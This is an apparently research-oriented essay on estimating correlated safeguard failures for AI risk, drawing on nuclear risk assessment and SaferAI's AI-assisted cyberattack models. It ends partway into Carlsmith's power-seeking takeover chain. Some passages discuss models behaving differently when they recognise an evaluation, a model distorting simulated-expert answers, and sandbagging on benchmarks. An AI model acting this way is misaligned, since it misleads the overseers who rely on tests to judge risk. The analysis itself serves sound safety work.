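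Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's judgement as a small set of data when estimating the numbers. Suppose an expert thinks the rollout misses 80% of hidden faults and is about as confident as someone who has seen ten cases. That counts as 8 misses in 10. If staged tests then produce 18 misses in 20, the combined estimate is 26/30, or about 0.87. As more tests are run, their results gradually outweigh the expert's judgement.

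Jackson and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks are useful when data are scarce and don't require a history of catastrophes. An analyst can fill in the probability tables with expert judgement, but if no data arrive, the results still rest on opinion. Jackson and colleagues also warn that there may be too little information to fill in a complex network, and acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. One way to check a network is to give it only what people knew before a real incident and see whether it assigns that incident a high probability.

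### Copulas

Suppose AI agents from two rival vendors tend to perform worst on the same nights, but nobody knows why. Without a known cause to represent as a node, the analyst can use a *copula*, a function that combines two probability distributions into a joint one. The copula leaves each agent's own distribution unchanged, so the analyst chooses the dependence between them separately.

In an illustrative case, two power agents are each scored every night on how steadily they kept the electricity flowing. In two years of records, when the first agent has a night in its worst 10%, the second has one in its own worst 10% about 32% of the time, compared with 10% if they were independent. Each agent has a blackout on its worst 1 night in 1,000. For the event tree, the analyst needs the probability that the second agent has a blackout when the first does, but has to extrapolate it because two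 years contain fewer than 1,000 nights.

The table compares two common copulas, both fitted to the 32%. The *Gaussian* copula borrows its dependence from a pair of correlated bell curves, here with a correlation of 0.5. The *Clayton* copula links the bad ends of the two distributions more tightly than the good ends. Its formula is

C(*u*, *v*) = (*u*^(−θ) + *v*^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

where C(*u*, *v*) is the probability that the first agent is in its worst fraction *u* of nights while the second is in its worst fraction *v*. Here θ is 0.435.

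| If the first agent is in its … | Chance that the second is too: independent | Gaussian | Clayton |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst 10% of nights | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| worst 1% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| worst 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.215 |

Each agent has a blackout about once every three years. If the blackouts were independent, both agents would have one on the same night about once every 2,700 years. The estimate rises to about once every 50 years with the Gaussian copula and about once every 13 years with the Clayton copula. Both copulas fit the two years of scores equally well at the level where the analyst matched them, so the fourfold difference between their estimates comes entirely from the choice of formula.

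An analyst who chooses the Gaussian copula assumes that the most extreme nights mostly have separate causes. As nights get more extreme, the chance of a joint failure approaches zero. With the Clayton copula, it levels off at about 0.20, so an analyst who chooses it assumes that a fair number of even the worst nights have a shared cause. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used the Gaussian copula to price bundles of mortgages, and critics later blamed it for making mass defaults look too unlikely.

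The Gaussian assumption seems hard to defend for AI systems when a shared update or a published prompt weakness could cause the worst failures. Such events may be rare, but each one affects both agents. But an analyst who can make this argument already knows a possible cause, and it would usually be better to name that cause, estimate how often it happens, and use a copula only for the remaining dependence.

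### Where an AI analyst could find the numbers

Murray and colleagues point out that there is still little data on harm directly linked to AI systems, which limits how well public records of AI incidents can substitute for the nuclear databases. The workshop participants added that companies may report selectively, that damage estimates vary widely, and that records often don't show which AI capabilities were involved.

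Estimating dependence requires even more detailed data. To calculate an alpha factor, an analyst must know how many copies of the failed system faced the same conditions and how many of them failed. A report that one hospital's assistant gave a dangerous answer doesn't show whether forty other hospitals asked the same question and got a safe one. Providers could collect this information because they know which customers run each version. After every serious failure, they could test the same input on the other deployments' configurations and record both failures and successes.

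Agreement data are much more plentiful, and an analyst can use them to estimate a beta factor. In the earlier illustrative table, the two dependent models each got 100 questions out of 1,000 wrong, and 50 of those questions were the same. After allowing for errors that would coincide by chance, the analyst gets a β of about 0.47. This figure, like the agreement rates behind it, may suit a branch about routine errors but not one about rare disasters.

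Staged tests come closest to providing the data a tree requires, because engineers can give every safeguard the same dangerous situation and count the joint failures, but they need many trials. If three filters each miss 10% of requests and β is 0.1, about 11 requests in 1,000 would get past all three. A count of 11 has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 20, so 1,000 trials would only narrow β to between about 0.05 and 0.2.

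Workshop participants also worried that models may recognise an evaluation and behave differently, which could distort an estimate of dependence. If three filters run on one model, and that model is more careful when it detects a test, all three will do well in the laboratory but may all become less careful in deployment. The test would then have missed a common cause of failure.

Even a well-measured beta factor may be wrong after the next release. Suppose a new version of the model cuts each filter's separate misses from 9% of requests to 3% but leaves misses from the shared flaw at 1%. Each filter now misses 4% of requests, and about 1% still get past all three. β has risen from 0.1 to 0.25, although the shared flaw is no worse. An analyst who multiplied the new miss rate by the old β would estimate that about 0.4% of requests get past all three filters, which is too low by a factor of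 2.5.

If the new version had fixed the shared flaw and nothing else, the old β would be too high. That estimate carries over only if retraining reduces shared and separate failures in the same proportion, and there is no reason to expect that. Reactor operators may keep a pump design for decades, which gives engineers time to collect failure data and revise their estimates, but an AI provider may replace its model within months.

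The analyst could instead carry over the shared failure's frequency of 0.01 and check it against the new version. Testing whether the flaw is still there requires writing new requests of the same kind as those all three filters missed before, keeping them out of the training data, and counting the joint failures again. Repeating the old requests would be quicker, but the provider has probably used them to train the new version, so a perfect score might mean only that the filters have learned them.

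## Estimates when the strength of dependence is unknown

The provider of a newly trained model may have no counts of joint failures and know of no shared cause. Suppose the analyst in the illustrative update example knows only that there are 2 faulty updates a year and that the safeguards' marginal failure probabilities are 0.1 for the tests, 0.2 for the rollout and 0.05 for the manual fallback. These figures still limit how often all three safeguards can fail together.

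### Bounds from the marginals alone

The fallback fails on 50 faults in 1,000, so at most 50 can get past all three safeguards. In general, the probability that several events all happen can't exceed the probability of the least likely one.

To find the lower limit, the analyst looks at successes. If safeguard *i* fails with probability pᵢ, it works with probability 1 − pᵢ. The probability that at least one of *n* safeguards works can't exceed the sum of these, which is *n* − (p₁ + … + pₙ). All *n* fail in the remaining cases, so the probability of that is at least one minus this sum. It can't be negative either, which gives

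max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all *n* fail) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

These limits are called the *Fréchet bounds*, after Maurice Fréchet. In the example, the marginals add up to 0.35, which is less than 2, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is 0.05. With 2 faulty updates a year, the frequency of catastrophe is between 0 and 0.1 per year (once a decade).

Nobody can narrow that range without more information, because both ends are possible. The 50 faults that defeat the fallback could all be among the 100 that the tests miss, and those 100 could all be among the 200 that the rollout misses. Or the tests and the rollout might never miss the same fault.

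The lower bound rises above zero only when the safeguards are weak. If three filters each miss 90% of a new kind of attack, the probability that all three miss it is between 0.7 and 0.9, so the analyst hardly needs to know how dependent the filters are.

Partial evidence can help a great deal. Suppose the provider has tried its safeguards only in pairs. It knows that of the 100 planted faults that the tests missed, 80 also escaped the rollout and 26 would have defeated the fallback. Since 80 + 26 is 106, at least 6 of the 100 faults must belong to both groups, and at most 26 can. The frequency of catastrophe is then between 0.012 and 0.052 per year. (The full trial gave 0.048.)

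### The Reactor Safety Study's middle value

The analysts of the Reactor Safety Study wanted a single number for each combination of failures. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, describe how they got it. The upper bound was the smallest marginal. The lower bound was the product that assumes independence, which is higher than the Fréchet bound and rules out safeguards that make up for each other's weaknesses. Unless they had reason to think the coupling was tight, the analysts took the geometric mean of the two bounds. In the update example this is

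√(0.001 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0071

per faulty update, or about 0.014 catastrophes a year.

The geometric mean's one real advantage is that it keeps the largest possible error factor as small as it can be. The two bounds, 0.002 and 0.1 a year, differ by a factor of 50, so their geometric mean, 0.014, is wrong by a factor of at most about 7. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) held that results accurate to about an order of magnitude are sufficient for risk assessment, and by that standard 0.014 is accurate enough.

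The guarantee is much less useful when the bounds are far apart. The Commission had the study reviewed by a group under Harold Lewis. The group's report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), examines the study's estimate of the probability that three adjacent control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction, all fail together. A single rod fails with probability 10⁻⁴, so three independent rods would all fail with probability 10⁻¹², the lower bound. For the upper bound, the study's analysts assumed that all three rods fail on 1% of the occasions when one does, which gives 10⁻⁶ instead of the smallest marginal, 10⁻⁴. The geometric mean of the two bounds is 10⁻⁹, which could be wrong by a factor of a thousand even if both bounds are right.

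Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They called the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think that the upper bound was equally far from the truth on the other side. The study used a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. If it had used a bell curve for the probability itself, the estimate would have been the ordinary average of the bounds, 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times as high. In the update example, the same change raises the estimate from 0.014 to 0.051 a year. This happens to be close to the trial's 0.048, but that isn't a good reason to prefer the ordinary average.

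Samanta and Mitra add that the method underestimates by more as components become more reliable. For two identical safeguards that each fail with probability *p*, the bounds are *p*² and *p*, and the geometric mean is *p*^1.5. The second safeguard's chance of failing, given that the first has failed, is therefore √*p*, which is 0.1 when *p* is 0.01 but only 0.01 when *p* is 0.0001. An analyst who uses the formula thus assumes that dependence weakens as safeguards improve. With AI filters, dependence grows instead if a new version fixes only the misses that the filters don't share.

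### What the Lewis review concluded

The control-rod formula drew more anger than anything else in the study's statistics. Lewis and colleagues thought this was because it was mathematically defined well enough for critics to prove it wrong, not because the study's conclusions depended on it more than on other assumptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) supports their second point. After comments on the draft, the study's analysts had tripled the probability of certain accidents in which a reactor fails to shut down, and the overall probability of an accident barely changed.

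Lewis and colleagues preferred to estimate from operating experience. In 659 reactor-years, inspectors had found one failed shutdown system, during a test in Germany. If such a fault lasts two weeks before a monthly test reveals it, the system fails on about 6 in 100,000 demands, which is four to five times the study's figure. But an estimate based on one failure is very uncertain. The upper end of its 95% interval is about 220 times the lower end, and the study's figure is well inside that interval.

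The group couldn't tell whether the study's estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The treatment of common-cause failures may have made it too low, but the study also adopted many cautious assumptions from regulators and did not account for operators improvising during an accident, which may have made it too high. But the group was sure that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated", partly because nobody had been able to quantify common-cause failures. The study gave its uncertainty as a factor of 5, which Lewis and colleagues thought was too small, though they did not offer another number. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed about the uncertainty.

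The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's results were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4. In March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted. At the study's estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in 500 reactor-years would have been about 2.5%. One partial melt can't settle the argument, but it is some evidence against the view that the estimate was too pessimistic.

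Lewis and colleagues still called the method of fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the Commission to use it more, although one of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience had already established. When there was too little data, they advised giving bounds instead of a single number and carrying the uncertainty through every later stage of the calculation. They added that bounds are useful only if they aren't too wide, so they would have seen little use in a lower bound of zero.

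### Five levels of dependence

Samanta and Mitra mainly studied people who repeat a mistake, such as an operator who leaves one valve closed after maintenance and then does the same with the next. THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, deals with this kind of dependence. Swain and Guttmann set it out in a 1983 handbook for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NUREG/CR-1278. The analyst judges which of five levels best describes how strongly each task depends on the one before. Each level has a formula that converts the task's marginal probability of failure, *p*, into its probability of failure given that the previous task failed.

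The table applies each level to the rollout and the fallback in the update example. The tests come first, so their probability stays at 0.1.

| Level of dependence | Formula | Rollout fails | Fallback fails | Catastrophes per year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 0.24 | 0.098 | 0.0047 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.012 |
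| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.063 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

All five formulas have the form *w* + (1 − *w*)*p*, where *w* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. We can read *w* as the chance that the earlier failure guarantees the next one. After an earlier failure, even a nearly perfect safeguard therefore fails at least 5% of the time at the low level and at least half the time at the high level. Dependence thus doesn't vanish as safeguards improve, as it does with the geometric mean.

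However, the last row of the table is impossible. If dependence were complete, the fallback would fail on all 100 faults that the tests miss, but it fails on only 50 faults altogether. The resulting estimate of 0.2 a year is twice the Fréchet upper bound. Dropping the rollout from the tree makes the high level impossible too, since the tests and the fallback would then fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.525 = 0.0525, slightly more than the fallback's own failure probability of 0.05.

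The formulas use only the marginal probability of the later task, so they don't rule out such contradictions. Their totals also depend on the order in which the analyst lists the safeguards. With the fallback listed first, the high level of dependence gives 0.033 a year instead of 0.063, although the order can't affect the probability that all three fail. An analyst who uses the levels should at least check every result against the smallest marginal probability.

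A single level of dependence rarely suits a whole tree. For the rollout, the trial's conditional probability of 0.8 lies between high and complete dependence, and the fallback's 0.3 lies between moderate and high.

### Which of them suits AI

The Fréchet bounds require the weakest assumptions, but the marginals must still be correct and refer to the same set of faults. If the fallback's 0.05 came from ordinary nights with no faulty update, the analyst couldn't use it. The upper bound would then depend only on the tests' 0.1 and would double to 0.2 a year.

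The upper bound also depends only on the most reliable safeguard, however many there are. To keep catastrophes below one in a thousand years whatever the dependence, the distributors need a single safeguard that fails on no more than 1 faulty update in 2,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 trials without a failure. Few providers could run that many, so most claims of very high safety for AI systems will rest on an assumption about dependence, stated or not.

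THERP requires the analyst to choose a level of dependence at each step, which is useful because safeguards can depend on each other to different degrees. But Swain and Guttmann wrote their guidance on choosing a level with people in control rooms in mind. It covers factors such as how close together two tasks are in time and whether the same person does both. An analyst assessing two filters that run on the same model with different instructions would have to decide without such guidance whether the dependence is moderate or high, and in the update example that choice changes the total by a factor of five.

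Sometimes the whole range leads to the same decision, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate the dependence. Suppose each catastrophe in the example does $1 billion of damage, and the distributors are considering a measure that would remove the risk. If the safeguards don't compensate for each other's weaknesses, the frequency is between 0.002 and 0.1 a year, so the measure would prevent between $2 million and $100 million of expected damage annually. Wherever the frequency falls in that range, the measure is worth buying at $1 million a year but not at $150 million, at least on financial grounds.

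At $20 million a year, the decision depends on whether the distributors use the mean or the median. Expected damage requires the mean. If the two bounds mark the 5% and 95% points of the log-normal distribution, the mean is about 0.029 a year and the benefit is $29 million, so the distributors would accept. They would refuse if they used the geometric mean of 0.014, which is the distribution's median and puts the benefit at only $14 million. Lewis and colleagues report that some readers of the Reactor Safety Study mistook its medians for means and so thought it predicted fewer failures than it did.

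A conventional middle value is therefore defensible for a first sorting of scenarios, as long as the bounds are within a factor of a hundred or so and the analyst labels the value as a convention. It is much harder to defend when a decision would change somewhere between the bounds, because the decision then depends on a choice of formula that the analyst has no evidence for.

In that situation it is better to work out how much dependence it would take to change the decision. At $20 million, the measure is worth its cost if catastrophes happen more than 0.02 times a year. With 2 faulty updates a year and tests that miss a tenth of them, 0.2 faults a year pass the tests, so more than 1 in 10 of those would have to defeat both the rollout and the fallback. Under independence, 1 in 100 would. Engineers can probably say something useful about whether the fraction exceeds 1 in 10, even if they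 don't know what level of dependence to assign.

They can also test it. The provider could plant faults until 100 had passed the tests, then try those 100 against the other two safeguards. If 24 got past both, the estimate would be 0.24, with a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.33. That interval is still too wide to give a precise total, but all of it is above 0.1, so the distributors should buy the measure.

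## Uncertainty shared between the estimates

A trial with planted faults is a good guide to real faults only if the planted faults resemble real ones. If the provider's engineers tend to plant faults that are easy to spot, the trial will make the tests, the rollout and the fallback all look better than they are. All three estimated failure probabilities will then be too low, even if the safeguards fail independently.

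*Shared uncertainty* is ignorance of one quantity that makes several estimates too high or too low together. It exists only in the analyst's estimates, unlike a flaw in a model that two filters run on, which makes the filters themselves fail together. Both introduce error in much the same way when the estimated probabilities are multiplied.

### One unknown number, used three times

Take an illustrative company with three safeguards of the same design. They fail independently, each with the same probability *q*. The analyst doesn't know *q* but thinks that 0.01 and 0.19 are equally likely, so its mean is 0.1. Putting 0.1 on all three branches gives 0.1³ = 0.001 for the probability that all three fail. But whichever value is right applies to all three safeguards, so the analyst should average the two possible cubes:

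(0.01³ + 0.19³) / 2 ≈ 0.0034

That is more than three times as high as 0.001. If *q* is 0.19 instead of 0.1, the cube is nearly seven times as large, an increase of almost 0.006. The possibility that *q* is only 0.01 can't offset this, because the cube can fall by at most 0.001 before it reaches zero. The answer of 0.001 would be right if the safeguards' unknown failure probabilities were unrelated to each other.

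For two safeguards, the correction has a simple form:

mean of *q*² = (mean of *q*)² + variance of *q*

The mean of *q*² is the square of the mean plus the variance, which here is 0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.0181. The less the analyst knows about *q*, the larger the variance and the more the squared mean understates the result. For the probability that *at least one* of the three safeguards fails, using the mean gives a slight overstatement, 0.27 instead of the correct 0.25.

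George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan warned of this in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). Nuclear plants have many components of the same type, and an analyst usually has a single uncertain failure rate for all of them. Suppose an accident requires two valves of the same type to fail, and the analyst has a log-normal distribution for their shared failure probability, with the 95th percentile at ten times the median. The mean probability that both fail is then about seven times the square of the mean failure probability. Nuclear risk analysts call this effect state-of-knowledge correlation.

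Shared uncertainty can look exactly like real dependence. When the analyst in the example sees the first safeguard fail, 0.19 becomes by far the more likely value of *q*, and the probability that the second safeguard fails rises from 0.1 to 0.18. But after a thousand trials of one safeguard, the analyst would know which value was right, and further failures of that safeguard would no longer be evidence about the other two. Filters that share a flaw would still fail together after a million trials, and fixing them would require a redesign.

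Some comparisons can still be accurate when the estimates share an uncertainty. If the planted faults are too easy to detect, the provider will overrate both its present tests and a proposed replacement, but the estimated ratio between their miss rates may still be about right.

### Nine ways to attack with AI

In December 2025, SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which follow its rules for splitting an attack into steps. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) define each scenario by its attacker, target and method of attack. They kept realistic, distinct combinations in which they expected AI to help, and favoured common ones.

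The last column of the table compares two estimates of yearly damage. In one, attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI systems of October 2025, and in the other, AI gives them no real help.

| Attacker | Attack | Damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Tricks a small firm into paying an invoice to the wrong account | Rises most |
| One to three people | Buy stolen passwords, copy a firm's data and demand money | Rises |
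| One to three people | Steal passwords through deceptive emails and sell them to other criminals | Rises |
| About ten professionals | Flood a bank's or retailer's systems with traffic | Rises |
| About ten professionals | Hold a small company's data to ransom | Rises |
| About ten professionals | Hold a large company's data to ransom | Falls |
| Leading state-level group | Cuts off part of a regional electricity distributor's network | Rises |
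| Leading state-level group | Cuts off about a million customers of a multi-state utility | Rises |
| Top unit of a leading state | Steals weapon designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Falls |

Every model multiplies four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success does $200,000 of damage, the expected damage is $20 million. (These numbers are illustrative.)

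The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step of the attack. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving between its computers.

Some tactics split further into techniques, which are joined by an AND, OR or CHOICE gate. A CHOICE gate works like an OR gate, except that the attacker can try only one of the techniques. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of a thief who could smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick. Either method risks exposure, so the thief has to pick one.

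Suppose two techniques succeed with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. If they are independent, the AND gate gives 0.12 and the OR gate 0.58. The CHOICE gate gives a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, depending on how often attackers pick each technique.

### From benchmark scores to attack probabilities

The figures without AI come from police and industry statistics, past cases and expert review. SaferAI tested one reviewer by altering three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them. It had warned him that some values might be false, and he objected to all three. However, one of the altered values was the chance that attackers get their code to run, which SaferAI had raised from 50% to 85%. He proposed 60%, so the false figure may still have pulled his answer upward. A reviewer who starts from a finished set of estimates could be pulled the same way on many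 of them, which is another source of shared error.

To account for AI, SaferAI linked the four factors to scores on two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For five tasks from each benchmark, SaferAI asked experts to imagine an AI that can reliably solve that task and all easier ones, but nothing harder, and to estimate each factor for attackers who had that AI.

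The result is a curve relating benchmark score to each factor, which analysts can reuse when a new AI system comes out. It depends on two rather strong assumptions. One is that AI systems master tasks in order of difficulty, which Murray and colleagues say is only approximately true. The other is that skill at these tasks is a fair guide to everything else an attacker might want from an AI. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, though the first scenario in the table depends on that ability.

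Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part in its *Delphi study*, in which experts make estimates, discuss them and then revise them. They covered only one scenario, the ransom attack on a small company. That scenario has ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. For each estimate, they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range.

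The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also differed in how well they allowed for being wrong. An expert who took disagreement into account would give wider ranges for estimates further from the group's average. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the average and the width of its range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability on one factor, and another put a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value.

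### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts. It wrote five detailed characters with different cybersecurity backgrounds and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. A human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Three of the four factors multiplied together are quantities, so these differences compound. If the simulated experts' estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 54% below the human ones, the product would be ten times lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI multiplies the total damage were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

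The five characters also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and a second round of estimates didn't noticeably improve their answers. We would expect both results if most of their errors came from the one model that produced all their estimates. Averaging reduces only the errors that estimators don't share. If the errors of five estimators have a correlation of 0.8, their average is about as accurate as the average of 1.2 independent estimators. Adding more characters would then barely improve the average, though adding estimates from a different model might.

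Participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling disagreed about using AI models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues note in favour of the method that people who know both AI and the field at risk are scarce and expensive, but also that the method is circular, because the models supplying the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. A model that recognised the purpose of the questions might even distort its answers. Policymakers may also trust a human expert more than a model that forecasts equally well.

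SaferAI's work is circular in that Claude Sonnet 4.5 both supplied the estimates for eight scenarios and, through its score on Cybench, set the level that SaferAI called state of the art. The results would be too low if the model underrated what AI can do for attackers or did worse on the tests than it could have. There is no sign that it held back, but an independent estimator would have been a better check.

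### What the models found, and why two results fell

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The best of those systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Newer models, such as Claude Mythos, have since overtaken them, so attackers may already have better systems than those the results call "state of the art". The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks, but the mapping can't distinguish between systems that do so.

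No single factor explains the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts predicted that more attempts would draw more police attention. Most results are in charts without printed values, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The two falls are odd, since attackers who found AI unhelpful could simply not use it. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall seems to come from the arithmetic of ranges. For quantities, SaferAI fits a distribution with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m*, a highest value *b* and a mean of

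(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose the range without AI runs from 1 to 25 with a most likely value of 2, which gives a mean of about 5.7. If a simulated expert thinks AI changes nothing and keeps the most likely value at 2, but gives a narrower range of 1 to 5, the mean drops to 2.3. The simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the skewed ones they started from. Several small drops like this, multiplied together, could produce a large one.

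### How the simulation handles dependence

SaferAI combines the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which means drawing a random value for each factor, calculating the damage and repeating this many times. Each time, it picks one expert at random and draws the values for all the factors from that expert's estimates.

Taking all four factors from one expert at a time preserves much of the uncertainty they share. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each factor and another thinks it changes none of them. The damage is then multiplied by either 16 or 1, with a mean of 8.5. If the simulation mixed the two experts' answers factor by factor, each factor would be multiplied by 1.5 on average and the damage by only about 5. The human results have the lopsided shape that this method can produce. For the ransom attack on a small company, the mean is higher than at least three quarters of the draws,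 so a minority of very high draws dominates it.

After picking an expert, however, the simulation apparently draws each factor separately from that expert's ranges. An expert's uncertainty about whether AI helps attackers at all should affect every factor at once. Drawing the factors separately lets high values for some offset low values for others, so the mean comes out too low.

The network behind the simulation also allows factors to share a parent. Murray and colleagues mention the attacker's skill as one possibility. In the cyber models, the benchmark score partly serves this purpose, because a more capable AI raises several factors together. But each run in the published results uses a fixed score, so the score can't make the factors vary together within a run. SaferAI decided against copulas for simplicity.

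Variation in skill matters because each step's probability is conditional only on success at the step before. SaferAI regards this as equivalent to conditioning on success at all the earlier steps, since an attack that has failed at any step can't succeed. That is right if the experts imagine an attacker who has succeeded at every earlier step, but an expert who considers only the step just before will give too low an estimate. Suppose an attack has four steps, and half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the rest succeed at each with probability 0.3. The overall chance of success is 0.33. Conditioning each step only on success at the previous one gives 0.25, and ignoring differences in skill gives 0.13.

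SaferAI also assumes in its gates that the leak for unlisted routes is zero, which makes the estimates too low. The error should matter mostly where a tactic splits into techniques, because an expert who estimates a whole tactic can allow for unlisted methods.

Alternative routes to the same goal count as independent, which makes the estimates too high. With the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 used above, the OR gate gives 0.58. If the attackers who would succeed by the harder route would all have succeeded by the easier one too, the right answer is 0.4. With two routes, this error can never exceed a factor of two. (Where two routes share a step, SaferAI calculates that step once, so it avoids counting a single obstacle as two.)

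Finally, the model doesn't make the number of attackers depend on their chance of success, although an easier crime should attract more criminals. In the earlier example, if the success rate is equally likely to be 2%, which would attract 50 groups, or 8%, which would attract 150, the averages are still 5% and 100 groups, but the expected damage is $26 million instead of $20 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the omission. Their sampling method captures part of this link, because an expert who gives AI-assisted attacks a high chance of success may also expect more attackers.

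Most of the dependence that SaferAI leaves out would therefore raise its estimates. Other simplifications tend to inflate them, since the models assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. SaferAI presents its main results as multiples of the damage without AI, so an error that changes the damage with and without AI by the same factor cancels out. It is hard to say whether the multiples are too high or too low overall.

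### Whether to model every pair

SaferAI handles dependence more carefully than is usual. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent. They consider this assumption rarely justified, because an AI system's capabilities tend to rise together.

Shared uncertainty can be modeled by estimating the dependence between every pair of parameters, but ten parameters have 45 pairs. Jackson and colleagues warn that the added parameters might be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them, and see this as a practical argument for small models.

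Specifying 45 correlations is difficult in practice, partly because they also have to be consistent with each other. If the correlation between A and B is 0.9 and that between B and C is 0.9, the one between A and C must be at least 0.62. Experts who estimated the correlations one at a time would probably contradict themselves somewhere.

But leaving the pairs out amounts to estimating that all 45 correlations are exactly zero, which hardly anybody believes. The uncertainty about them remains, and a narrow range around a total may just mean that the analyst never asked how the parameters move together.

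An analyst can test whether dependence between the factors matters, without adding parameters, by running the simulation twice. The first run draws every factor independently. The second puts all the factors at the same percentile in each trial, so if one is at its 90th percentile, they all are. When the model multiplies its factors, the second run gives the highest mean that any dependence between them could produce. For the three safeguards with the unknown *q*, the two runs give means of 0.001 and 0.0034. If both results lead to the same decision, the analyst doesn't need to estimate the dependence within each of the 45 pairs. Otherwise, a common parent will usually be easier to estimate than the pairs.

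### When tests underestimate a model

The benchmark score is an input to most of the factors in all nine of SaferAI's scenarios, so an error in the score affects every scenario. Testers can easily underestimate an AI model if they give it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

Suppose a model belongs one level higher on the benchmark than its score suggests, and each of the four factors is 30% higher at that level. The damage is then 1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9 times the estimate. Correcting the mistake would also raise the damage estimates for the other scenarios, though not all by the same amount.

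Adding scenarios doesn't average out an error that the estimates share. In an illustrative case, nine scenarios each have an estimated damage of $1 billion a year, and each has a 20% chance that the right figure is $3 billion. The expected total is $12.6 billion a year whether or not the errors have a common cause. But the chance that all nine estimates are too low, so that the total is really $27 billion, is about 1 in 2 million if the errors are independent and 1 in 5 if they all come from one misleading test.

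Murray and colleagues call this "a massive common cause of underestimation" and expect that, in a model that included it, the probability of such a failure would outweigh every other parameter. Their published results assume the test scores are accurate. The network can already include the correction, because the analyst can enter a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The analyst would have to make the Cybench and BountyBench scores both depend on the same event, "the tests underestimated this model". Entering two separate ranges would treat the errors as unrelated, although the same team may have tested the same model in the same way.

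Someone would still have to estimate how likely that event is. One way to gather evidence is to give a second team more time and better tools and see how far the score rises. If it hardly rises, poor testing becomes a less likely explanation. Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because a model that held back for the first team might do the same for the second.

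## The dispute over multiplying probabilities along a chain

SaferAI could tie its estimates to benchmark scores and police statistics. No such figures exist for an AI system that takes power from humanity, so an analyst has to estimate the probability of every step by judgment. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assigns probabilities to six steps in this way and multiplies them. Both critics and defenders of this kind of estimate have since used Carlsmith's chain as a test case.

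### Six conditions for a takeover

Carlsmith considers what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. The chain ends in an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

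| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
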